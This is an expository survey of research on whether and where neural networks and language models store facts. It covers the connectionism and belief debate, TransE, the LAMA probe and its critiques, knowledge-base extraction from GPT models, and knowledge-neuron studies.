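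Ramsey and colleagues argue that every answer from Network A draws on many weights and every weight helps encode many propositions, so it makes no sense to ask whether the proposition that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer. They add that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" have no common feature that can be described in terms of units and weights, whereas common sense treats people who believe it as alike in a way that supports predictions.

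They also considered where else a belief might be. One suggestion was the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives "Dogs have fur". But activations, unlike weights, last only as long as the input does, and most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it. Another suggestion was the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but they saw no way to say that a particular inference used one disposition and not another.

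### Replies

The philosopher Andy Clark objected to what the argument assumes about common sense. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark holds that when we say someone believes the film begins at 11, we are describing how the whole person will act and answer, for instance that they will turn up late for a ten o'clock showing. The facts that make the description true are "not localized inner facts". This is close to Newell's knowledge level. However, Clark doesn't think belief depends on behaviour alone. If a person were a giant table with a ready-made output for every possible input, Clark thinks we might reasonably stop ascribing beliefs to them, because nothing they said would draw on stored experience.

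Clark also agreed that particular beliefs must be able to cause particular actions, and offered a test that works even if beliefs aren't stored in separate parts. A belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance wouldn't have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur.

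Stich replies to Clark in *Do True Believers Exist?* with an example about Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau's belief about the train led him to his conclusion, and he never thought of the hotel. Without the train belief, he might have thought of the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so by Clark's test the train belief would wrongly count as having played no part. The necessity test can fail in the same way on language models when a fact is stored redundantly.

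The test is also hard to apply to a network because many different sets of weights lack the belief that dogs have fur, and one has to choose which of them counts as Network A without it. A natural choice is the set that requires the smallest change to Network A's weights. In the matrix memory with keys at right angles, the smallest change that removes France's answer (measured by the sum of the squared changes) is exactly the subtraction described above, and it doesn't affect Chile's answer. Clark's question can therefore have a clear answer even where storage is distributed, though not necessarily in every network.

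Paul Smolensky, whose account of connectionism the original argument quotes at length, took up the claim that networks with the same belief have nothing in common. His reply, *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology* (1991), has the subtitle "A case for belief". The matrix gives a simple example of what they could have in common. Call its numbers a and b in the first row and c and d in the second. Every matrix that stores Paris as the capital of France satisfies

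0.6a + 0.8b = 10 and 0.6c + 0.8d = 5

however much the matrices differ otherwise. One could complain that these equations only restate that the memory gives the right answer. But they do so in terms of the weights, and they let one work out which changes to the weights would leave the answer alone, so they do support predictions.

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel attacked the central inference in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994). As they read it, the argument assumes that if the units and connections encoding one item are active, then every item encoded in them is active too. They built a network as a counterexample. The matrix memory is another, and it is easier to check. The memory uses all four numbers to answer for France, but Chile contributes zero to the answer. With the overlapping keys, Chile's contribution is 0.6 of Santiago, so a stored fact's role in an answer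 can be a matter of degree.

One might object that anything so cleanly separable isn't really distributed. That seems wrong for the matrix, where each fact is a pattern across all the numbers and no number belongs to a single fact. The objection has more force for Network A. The input codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight active units, and the hidden units apply a curved function to their inputs, so the network's answer isn't a sum with one term per proposition. Daniel Haybron (2000) argues that the problem, if there is one, comes from storing many items in the same weights, not from spreading each item out. A fact spread over a thousand weights that held nothing else would be easy to remove.

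Ramsey and his co-authors had conceded that someone might discover a hidden, separable encoding in networks like theirs, and that this would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to the critics to find one, which was fair in 1990. But distributed storage alone doesn't imply that a network has no separate facts, and it takes experiments to find out how separable the facts in a particular network are.

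Stich himself soon lost confidence in the larger conclusion. By the time he answered Clark, he thought eliminativism was probably neither true nor false. If common sense turned out to be badly wrong about beliefs, one could say either that beliefs don't exist or that people had been mistaken about what beliefs are like. He doubted that anything would settle which description was correct.

### Knowledge graphs turned into vectors

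Meanwhile, engineers kept training models on triples. In *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) returned to the family trees with a method that represents each person as a vector and each relationship as a matrix. They reported that it generalized better than any earlier published method. As knowledge graphs grew, researchers wanted similar methods that could handle millions of facts, mainly to guess the missing ones.

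TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues published in 2013, is about as simple as such a method can be. It gives every entity and every relation a vector, and training adjusts the vectors until, for the triples in the graph,

subject + relation ≈ object

At each step, the program takes a real triple and a false one made by swapping in a random subject or object. It moves the vectors so that the two sides of the equation are closer for the real triple than for the false one, by at least a set margin. To find the capital of France, the program adds the vectors for "France" and "capital" and looks for the entity whose vector is nearest the sum.

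Suppose France is at (1, 2) and "capital" is (3, −1). Their sum is (4, 1), where Paris is. Chile is at (0, 5), so its capital should be at (3, 4), where Santiago is. To change the capital of France to Lyon, which is at (4, 3), one could move France to (1, 4), but this would shift the answer to every other question about France by the same amount. Changing "capital" to (3, 1) would also work for France, but would put the capital of Chile at (3, 6). Or one could move Lyon to (4, 1), but then the model would have no way to distinguish it from Paris. Real models use many more dimensions, and an edit can often be made with small movements that do little harm. But no number in the model concerns only the capital of France.

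TransE therefore gives each entity and each relation its own set of numbers, but not each fact. In one experiment, the graph had 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations with 50 numbers each, or about 815,000 numbers for 483,142 training triples. With fewer than two numbers per triple, the model has to rely on regularities, as Hinton's network did. It can give a good score to a triple that nobody entered, which is the purpose of the method, but it can also give a bad score to a triple in the training data. This problem is worst for facts with several right answers. Adding the numbers for "has-aunt" to those for Colin gives a single point, so both of Colin's aunts have to be near that point, and therefore near each other, whatever else is true of them.

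### Logging what a system believes

David Chalmers, who had taken part in the debates over connectionism, gave the old dispute a new form in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 1990 work for the point that a network can correctly process a distributed representation of a sentence without first extracting its parts. The 2025 paper concerns propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would take a complete description of an AI system's computations, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. He is open to counting states that differ somewhat from human beliefs and desires, and he calls the task highly nontrivial. Even for people, it can only be done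 piecemeal, largely from their behaviour.

Mechanism logging would be an addition to the basic list, recording where possible which internal mechanisms are responsible for each attitude. The two should be kept separate because a system could have a long list of beliefs and no separate mechanism for any of them. Network A is an example, if something so small can be said to have beliefs. One can list its beliefs by presenting the sixteen propositions and noting which outputs are close to 1. If Ramsey and his co-authors are right, the mechanism recorded for each belief would have to be the whole network.

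Another extension, reason logging, faces Clouseau's problem because it would have to record whether a conclusion came from the belief about the train or the one about the hotel. Unlike Doyle's truth maintenance system, a neural network doesn't record justifications, so a researcher has to reconstruct the reasons by changing parts of the computation and seeing which changes affect the answer.

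## The LAMA probe, which treated language models as knowledge bases

TransE could predict missing triples, but only about things already in its graph. New facts mostly reach a knowledge base from text, and by the 2010s the field of relation extraction was working on turning sentences into triples. In 2019 a group that included researchers from this field asked whether a language model trained on the text could replace the knowledge base.

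### From sentences to triples

To get a triple out of "Dante was a poet. He was born in Florence", a program has to find the names, work out that "he" is Dante, decide which Dante and which Florence the text means (Alabama has a Florence too), and recognize that "was born in" expresses the relation "place of birth". The third step is called entity linking, and the fourth is relation extraction proper. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) complain that the components often need hand-labelled examples and a fixed list of relations, and that their errors accumulate. If each of the four steps were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 66% of the triples would be correct.

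A method called distant supervision avoided the expense of labelling examples by hand. If a knowledge base already contains (Dante, place of birth, Florence), a program can collect every sentence that mentions both Dante and Florence and treat them all as examples of how English expresses that relation. But some of these sentences, such as "Dante was exiled from Florence", don't express it. In *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* (2010), Sebastian Riedel, Limin Yao and Andrew McCallum assumed only that at least one of the sentences expresses the relation, and used a model to identify which. On articles from the New York Times, this cut errors by 31% compared with an earlier method.

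In 2013 Riedel and colleagues also dropped the fixed list of relations. Their "universal schema" is a very large table with a row for each pair of entities. Some of its columns are relations from existing databases, and others are phrases taken from text, such as "is a historian at". The method learns a vector for every row and column and uses them to predict which empty cells should be filled. For example, if the table records that someone is a historian at Harvard, the method can infer that this person is a professor there, without a handwritten rule connecting the two phrases. Because English phrases and database relations are both columns, one can query either.

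Riedel was the last-named author of Petroni and colleagues' paper. They wrote that language models need no schema and accept an open-ended set of questions, which are much the same advantages that a universal schema has. That similarity may not reflect any influence, but they clearly drew on earlier work for their data and scoring method. Most of their questions come from T-REx, a dataset in which Elsahar and colleagues had automatically matched Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences that express them, and the scoring method comes from the paper that introduced TransE.

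### How the test worked

Petroni and colleagues called their test LAMA, for "language model analysis". They counted a model as knowing the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it could fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence". For each relation they wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and put the subject of each triple in the first slot. The model then assigned a probability to every word on a list of about 21,000, and scored a point if the correct word had the highest probability. The percentages below are averages over relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with many.

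Some questions have several right answers. Kenya has diplomatic relations with many countries, so if the triple being tested has Uganda as its object, it would be unfair to penalize the model for ranking India higher. The scoring therefore follows the TransE paper and removes the other right answers in the data from the list before ranking the rest.

Every answer had to be a single token, which excluded answers such as "New York". Petroni and colleagues explain that generating longer answers requires extra settings, which would have obscured what they were trying to measure. They also asked only for objects, not for subjects or relations.

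They tested six models as they were, with no further training. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, did best overall. The questions came from four sources, with these results:

| Source | Questions | BERT-large | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (41 Wikidata relations, up to 1,000 facts each) | 34,039 | 32.3% | 33.8%, relation extractor |
| Google-RE (places and dates of birth, places of death) | 5,527 | 10.5% | 7.6%, relation extractor |
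| ConceptNet (common sense, such as what birds have) | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8%, always giving the commonest answer |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles, reworded with a blank) | 305 | 17.4% | 37.5%, a system that searches Wikipedia |

The near-tie on T-REx attracted the most interest because the relation extractor had a lot of help. Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences known to express the facts, along with an "oracle" for entity linking. If the extractor found any triple with the right relation in a sentence, the oracle corrected the triple's subject and object. With ordinary name matching instead of the oracle, the extractor's score fell from 33.8% to 6.1%. BERT had to answer from its weights, although its training text included Wikipedia and so probably most of the same sentences.

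But a score of 32.3% is less impressive given that always answering with the most common object for each relation scores 22.0%. Scores also varied widely between types of relation. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", but only two of the 41 relations were one-to-one. On the 16 many-to-many relations it scored 24.3%, compared with 22.0% for the most common object and 36.7% for the relation extractor. So BERT-large was least like a knowledge base on relations where a subject has several objects, which are very common in real knowledge bases.

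Some answers were marked wrong because of flaws in the test. BERT completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", but the expected answer was "dog". It said a Philippine television show was created in Manila, which is probably true, but the template was meant to elicit the country. The correct word was among BERT's top ten predictions in around 60% of cases.

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might do well because it had learned which objects tend to occur near which subjects, without "understanding" any sentence that connects them. One of their results fits this worry. BERT did better on facts whose object appeared often in its training text, but not on facts whose subject appeared often. A model that had learned facts about particular subjects should presumably do better on subjects that appeared more often.

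They also argued that the scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, since a different template might have elicited more facts. They compared this to measuring the accuracy of a knowledge base. If a relation's identifier is "works-for" and a user asks for "is-working-for", the knowledge base returns nothing even though it contains the fact.

Filling in a LAMA template is only partly like querying a knowledge base. Wikidata users can look up the right identifier, but nobody has a list of the right phrases for BERT. A wrong identifier normally returns nothing, whereas a poor template still returns a word, which may be correct by luck. LAMA can therefore miss facts that a model has learned and count facts that it hasn't. Most objections to LAMA concern one of these two errors.

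### Knowing and guessing

BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. But *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) found that it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Albanian for Orane Demazis, who were also French actors. BERT seemed to be guessing from the names. Many LAMA questions can be answered this way. In 12% of the triples, the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___", and for the manufacturer relation the figure is 81%.

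Poerner and colleagues removed those triples. They then removed triples about people if BERT could guess the answer from part of the person's name. For example, they asked BERT in which language "Jean" is a common name, and removed the triple if the correct answer was among its first three guesses. On the T-REx and Google-RE questions together, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 23.0%, and the smaller BERT-base's fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

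The filter may remove real knowledge along with the guesses, since BERT may well have learned who makes the Fiat Multipla. Another of their experiments partly addresses this concern. They replaced each name in the question with a vector for that particular person or thing, learned separately from Wikipedia, so that the input no longer contained the spelling. This version scored 29.1% on the full set and 28.2% on the filtered one. The remaining questions were therefore not much harder in themselves, and most of the drop in BERT's score probably came from losing the clues in the names.

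Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into the LAMA questions. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On the many-to-one T-REx relations, where many subjects can share one object, its first answer was the same with and without "not" in 45.0% of cases, and on many-to-many relations in 54.2%. They also put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT had answered correctly. With "Microsoft?" in front, BERT's first answer for the owner of Lexus changed from Toyota to Microsoft. Accuracy on the many-to-one relations fell from 100% to about 40% when the added word was a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly, and to 78% when it was a random word.

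Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT's success on LAMA owed more to shallow pattern matching than to the recall of facts.

The negation result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. A model may have learned that birds fly and still answer wrongly because it ignores the word "not." Their own control experiment also suggests this. They trained a BERT model from scratch on invented sentences, half of them negative, and it got only about 20% of new cases right. After further training on labelled true and false sentences, it got all of them right. Later models also handle negation much better. The effect of the misleading words is harder to explain away, because the words just before a query don't change what a knowledge base returns.

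Jiang and colleagues found facts that LAMA's original templates had missed. To find better prompts, they explicitly borrowed distant supervision, collecting Wikipedia sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known triple and turning the words around them into templates. They also made paraphrases by translating templates into German and back. For each relation, they then kept the template that worked best on a separate set of triples. This raised BERT-large's score from 32.3% to 39.4% and BERT-base's from 31.1% to 34.1%. Combining the answers from several templates brought BERT-base to 39.6%.

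However, prompts chosen for their success on other triples can carry information about the answers. Jiang and colleagues noticed that more than half of the answers for native language are "French", so a prompt that makes the model more likely to answer "French" will score well regardless of which facts the model has stored. When they gave each distinct answer equal weight, always choosing the most common one scored only 2.2%.

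Zexuan Zhong, Dan Friedman and Danqi Chen examined this problem in a 2021 paper subtitled "Learning vs. Learning to Recall". They trained the prompt as a series of vectors instead of searching for words, and correctly predicted 6.4% more of the LAMA facts than the best earlier method. As a control, they also trained prompts for a model with random weights, which contains no facts. It still answered some questions correctly, so the prompts must have picked up regularities in the training triples. On questions that the controls couldn't answer, the trained prompts still did better than handwritten ones. The trained prompts were therefore both learning from the triples and recalling facts from the model, and a single accuracy figure can't separate the two.

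In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Yanai Elazar, Nora Kassner and colleagues tested whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 templates, with several wordings for each of 38 LAMA relations. Given two wordings of the same question, BERT-large gave the same answer only about 61% of the time. It answered correctly under every wording for fewer than a third of the facts.

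This result fits poorly with the comparison to relation identifiers. If unfamiliar wording were like a wrong identifier, BERT should have returned no answer, but it gave a different one. BERT also fails Levesque's requirement that questions with the same meaning get the same answer. Consistency isn't enough, though, since a model that always answered "French" would be consistent. ParaRel later supplied material for CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues used to test their edits to GPT, and in 2026 Elhelo and colleagues extended the question of consistency from different wordings to different tasks.

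### Putting a whole knowledge base in

LAMA tested what models had picked up from ordinary text. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, researchers trained models directly on 46 million Wikidata triples. Each training example gave a subject and a relation, and the model had to produce the object. If a subject had several objects for a relation, the researchers kept one at random, which avoided the many-to-many problem.

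The largest model, Meta's LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 81.64% on a sample of 10,000 of the triples it had trained on. This score, called F1, gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The model recalled many facts, but a database would have returned all of them exactly. The model did become more flexible. After a little training on questions in ordinary English, it could answer them better than a model that had never seen the triples.

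The models were much worse at reversing facts. The researchers chose seven pairs of inverse relations and included only one direction in the training data. As training went on, the models got better at the direction they had seen, but their answers in the other direction hardly improved. Hinton's family-tree network had the same limit by design. The design of these models allowed questions about either end of a triple, but they had mostly learned to go from one end to the other.

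### Getting a whole knowledge base out

A test like LAMA can find only the knowledge its designers thought to ask about. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to write out all of a model's factual knowledge. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for triples about Vannevar Bush, an engineer who in 1945 imagined a system of linked documents. They then used the model to pick out the names among the objects, such as MIT, and asked for triples about each of those, repeating this for ten rounds. The idea came from a smaller 2023 project by Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and colleagues, *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*.

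The result, GPTKB, has 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. Building it took 27 hours and cost about $3,500, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per correct triple. An earlier estimate put the cost of knowledge bases built by hand at $2 to $6 per triple. If cost were all that mattered, this would end the knowledge acquisition bottleneck that had held up MYCIN and Cyc.

Hu and colleagues checked a sample of the triples against web pages and could confirm only 31%. Another 61% were plausible but unconfirmed, and 7% were false. They remark that "belief base" would be as good a name as "knowledge base". Some of the triples also contradict each other. The river Elbe appears under five names, with a length of 1,094 km under three of them and 1,091 km under the other two. Of 318,000 triples stating that one person is married to another, only 8,000 have a counterpart in the other direction.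 The model's difficulty with inverse relations may explain some of this gap, but in some cases the model may just not have mentioned the marriage when asked about the other spouse.

Better models produced more accurate triples. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1 and judged 75.5% of the triples true and 19.5% false. The latest version, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), has 38.4 million triples from GPT-5.1. Human checkers found 94.5% of a sample of 200 to be true and 2% false. The method and the categories changed between versions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but low accuracy is no longer the main objection to treating language models as knowledge bases.

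The 2026 paper concentrates on telling apart things that share a name, a problem relation extraction had faced from the beginning. Hu and colleagues point out that the strings of letters language models learn from come with no stable identifiers for the things they stand for. A program that treats each string as one thing merges Munich the city with *Munich* the film, and splits one region of France into two because its name has two forms. Their program gives every entity an identifier and a short description, as Wikidata does. When a new name turns up, the program gives the model the triple it came from and the descriptions of similar entries, and the model checks whether the name matches one of them. If the triple lists "Munich" as an actor's notable work, it can't mean the city, so the name gets a new entry.

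With strings as identifiers, the knowledge base listed 365 entities as members of the eurozone. The new method reduced this to 30, still more than the real 21, partly because the model sometimes treated a country and its government as separate members. The new knowledge base also distinguishes 309 entities called "Faculty of Law". The extraction program assigned the facts in GPTKB their addresses, so those addresses aren't evidence that the facts had particular locations in the model's weights.

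If a model stored facts at particular addresses, listing everything under one address should also give the same result each time. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran smaller extractions on three topics, ten times each, with the model's randomness set to zero. Repeated runs produced about the same number of entities, but the exact-match overlap between two runs was only 33% for ancient Babylon and 51% for companies in Germany's main share index. Some of the mismatches were the same entity worded differently, and popular entities reappeared more reliably than obscure ones.

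Some extractions never finished. GPT-4.1-mini stopped producing new entities about Babylon after some 1,700, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 when the researchers stopped it after four days. Most of what it added was made up or off topic, such as Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Unlike a database, which has a definite number of entries, a language model can always produce another one, so it takes some outside check to separate knowledge from invention.

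Language models are still weak on the many-to-many relations that gave BERT trouble. *The Canonical Order Problem* (Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list complete sets, such as the 16 states of Germany. Google's Gemma-3 12B usually listed all 16 in alphabetical order, but when the researchers started the list with nine states chosen at random, it often left out Bremen. On sets of more than 50 items, the larger Gemma-3 27B scored 83.4% when the list began with the usual first item and 57.5% when it began with several items in shuffled order.

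Schrader and colleagues also tracked how the ranking of possible next words changes from layer to layer. For the planets, all the remaining names rose towards the top in the middle layers, and later layers put them into their usual order. When the model left some Formula 1 champions out of a list, their names had often ranked high while it was writing, but never first. A missing name therefore doesn't show that the model had no record of it. In a knowledge base, the 16 triples about German states have no order, so a program can find Bremen whichever triple it starts from.

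## Knowledge neurons and entity cells

LAMA measured which facts a model could produce, but not where in the model they came from. From 2020, several groups looked for the source in individual neurons, the numbers between the two matrices of an MLP layer. The study that started this work was hardly about facts, although later papers often cite it as if it were.

### Reading an MLP layer as a memory

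Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, begin with the formula for an MLP layer. Without its constant terms, it is

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector at one token position, K and V are the two matrices, and f is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Multiplying x by Kᵀ gives the dot product of x with each row of K. Geva and colleagues call the rows of K keys and the rows of V values. If x is similar to the seventh key, the seventh neuron gets a large number, and the layer multiplies the seventh value by that number and adds the result to its output.

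This is close to the matrix memory that held the capitals of France and Chile. If f were removed, K and V would multiply out to a single matrix, the sum of one key-and-value grid per neuron, exactly as in that memory. With f, keys that point away from the input contribute nothing, which removes some of the interference. Geva and colleagues took the comparison directly from research on memory networks, which are neural networks with a built-in store of vectors, rather than from databases. They cite a 2015 version by Sukhbaatar and colleagues.

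The formula fits any MLP layer, even an untrained one, so it isn't evidence that the layer stores anything useful. To find out what the keys detect, Geva and colleagues randomly picked ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most, and had graduate students look for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

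The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Keys in higher layers responded to text that stopped partway through a range of times, or to text about television shows. Most patterns up to layer 9 concerned the wording, often just the last word, while those from layer 10 on mostly concerned the topic. None of the examples is a key for a particular fact, such as Paris being the capital of France. The closest is a key for the "part of" relation, which responded to text about a member of the Indian delegation and to text about *Toy Story* being on a list of films, so it wasn't tied to a particular subject or object.

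Geva and colleagues also converted each value into scores for possible next tokens, then compared the highest-scoring token with the word that followed the key's most activating text. For instance, one value in layer 15 gives its highest score to "each", and the text "But when bees and wasps resemble" activates its key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In higher layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low.

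Individual memories rarely determined a layer's output either. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value.

Some later papers describe these results differently. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) credits Geva and colleagues with finding neurons that map a country to its capital, which they didn't report. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) cites them for the claim that MLP layers store factual knowledge. Geva and colleagues actually showed that MLP neurons detect patterns in text, which may or may not be how a model stores facts.

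That finding has held up in newer models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared MLP neurons in five models with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into interpretable parts. The neurons were almost as easy to interpret. However, some of the tests are not very demanding. One measures how well a simple classifier can predict a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from the activations. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder scored 0.846 and the MLP neurons 0.827, but a model with random weights also scored 0.798, so neurons can evidently carry recognizable information about a text without any training.

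### About four neurons per fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) started from the key-value reading and proposed that particular neurons express particular facts. They borrowed LAMA's fact triples, Wikidata relations and fill-in-the-blank test. They tested BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, on 27,738 facts using the ParaRel templates, which provided between eight and nine wordings per relation on average.

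Their method first gives every neuron a score for each prompt. Let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value w, and let w̄ be the value it normally takes for that prompt. The score is

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

This technique, called integrated gradients, amounts to gradually turning the neuron up from zero to its normal value and adding up the changes in the probability of an answer such as "Dublin". Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. If nothing else varies, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. So if "Dublin" has a probability of 50% normally and 42% with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.08.

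For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. Some of these might have to do with the prompt's grammar or a particular word in it, so the paper compared different wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that at least 70% of the wordings shared. It then raised or lowered this threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons was between two and five. The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. This number is small partly because the procedure aimed for a small number, though it is often taken as a discovery about BERT.

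Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These changes are relative, so setting the neurons to zero would lower a probability of 50% to about 35%, and the answer might well remain BERT's first choice. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons by how active they were, setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%.

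The 29% drop isn't very surprising, since the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The small overlap between facts with different relations is better evidence that the neurons have something to do with specific facts. Two such facts shared only 0.09 neurons on average. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23, so some of the neurons for Ireland's capital probably concern capitals in general.

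The neurons also responded to text from the web. Those for Ireland's capital were very active on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", with "Dublin" blanked out, and much less active on a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination. Across all the facts, the average activation was 0.485 for text that mentioned both subject and object, and 0.019 for text chosen only because it mentioned the subject. But in the second group the blank replaced a random word instead of the object, so part of the difference may come from the kind of word that was missing.

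Dai and colleagues then tried to edit facts. They excluded neurons shared by many facts with the same relation. From the value rows of the remaining neurons, they subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4% of cases. The same operation on random neurons never produced the intended answer. They also tried to erase whole relations by setting 20 value rows to zero. When they did this for place of birth, BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the right words, rose by 106.6% on that relation and by 1.1% on others. They presented both experiments as proofs of concept.

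One difficulty is that BERT-base, with 36,864 neurons, has too few for each fact to have its own. At 4.13 neurons per fact, the facts in this test alone would need about 114,600, so each neuron would have to serve three of them on average, and BERT has learned many other things. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) makes this argument more generally, and recommends studying features, which can involve many neurons, rather than individual neurons. A fact that depends on four neurons isn't localized in the strict sense if each of the four also helps to express several other facts.

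### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar instead of facts about the world. English allows "those horses" but not "that horses". They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in this way and searched BERT for the responsible neurons, just as Dai and colleagues had done for facts. They found a singular neuron for "this" and "that" and a plural neuron for "these" and "those". The search identified the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those", and for none they paired with "this" or "that". When they set it to zero, plural words became less probable, including words they hadn't used in the search, such as "both" and "several".

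By this standard, BERT stores grammatical number at least as neatly as it stores facts such as the capital of Ireland. But suppressing the neurons hardly changed its answers. In the test where suppression had the most effect, the share of grammatical answers fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite experiments on facts by Yao and colleagues, where editing knowledge neurons produced the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

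The plural neuron didn't quite match the grammatical category, either. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less probable. "Scattered" can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it more often goes with a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, and this only roughly matches the grammatical rule.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns are regularities in how tokens appear together that can often be described in terms of grammar or facts but don't fit either category exactly. On this view, a neuron for Ireland's capital makes "Dublin" more probable in the kinds of text where "Dublin" usually comes next, and it is more or less a coincidence if those texts express the fact. They also cite as support edits that failed to carry over to reversed sentences and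 synonyms.

Finding neurons for grammar doesn't rule out neurons for facts. A model could handle both the same way, and Niu and colleagues suspect that it does. The small effect on BERT's answers isn't decisive either, because a fact stored in several places would survive the loss of one copy. "Scattered" is the more interesting evidence. Smith's knowledge representation hypothesis requires parts that an observer can read as statements and that also help cause the system's behaviour. The plural neuron affects the behaviour, but "this noun is plural" isn't quite the right reading of it.

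*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports a more damaging result for the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Balogh scored neurons on 20 factual prompts and found eight neurons that were each among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The score is meant to find neurons that support the answer, so this result is hard to explain unless switching off twenty neurons at once has a very different effect from switching off one. Balogh compares these neurons to highway signs, which direct traffic to a place without containing it. However, the experiment covers only one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT, where facts with different relations had almost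 no neurons in common.

### Different wordings, different neurons

By keeping only the neurons that different wordings share, Dai and colleagues assumed that a fact has such neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 and two of Meta's Llama models. They searched for neurons separately for each wording of a fact and calculated

consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

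They then called facts below a certain score inconsistent. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of the facts were inconsistent under all three search methods. That figure depends on the chosen cutoff, but the scores themselves were low. Even the facts classed as consistent averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the method, so for a typical one of these facts, more than 80% of the neurons were found with only one wording.

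Chen and colleagues next tried erasing facts. When they erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact in Llama 3, the erasure scored only 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well it carried over to other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised this score to 0.40 but also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 105%.

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the original idea with "query localization", in which neurons belong to a particular query rather than to the fact, and attention selects the neurons used for that query. When they weakened the strongest attention links, the activations of the query's own neurons fell, while those of random neurons and neurons for other wordings changed little. They treat the original idea as a simplified case in which different wordings happen to lead to the same neurons.

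On this view, small groups of MLP neurons are still responsible for an answer, but the model is much less like a knowledge base. If each wording of a question has its own neurons, there is no single entry to correct, and editing the answer to one wording may leave the answers to the others unchanged. Niu and colleagues could reasonably reply that if MLP layers store token expression patterns, different wordings should involve different neurons.

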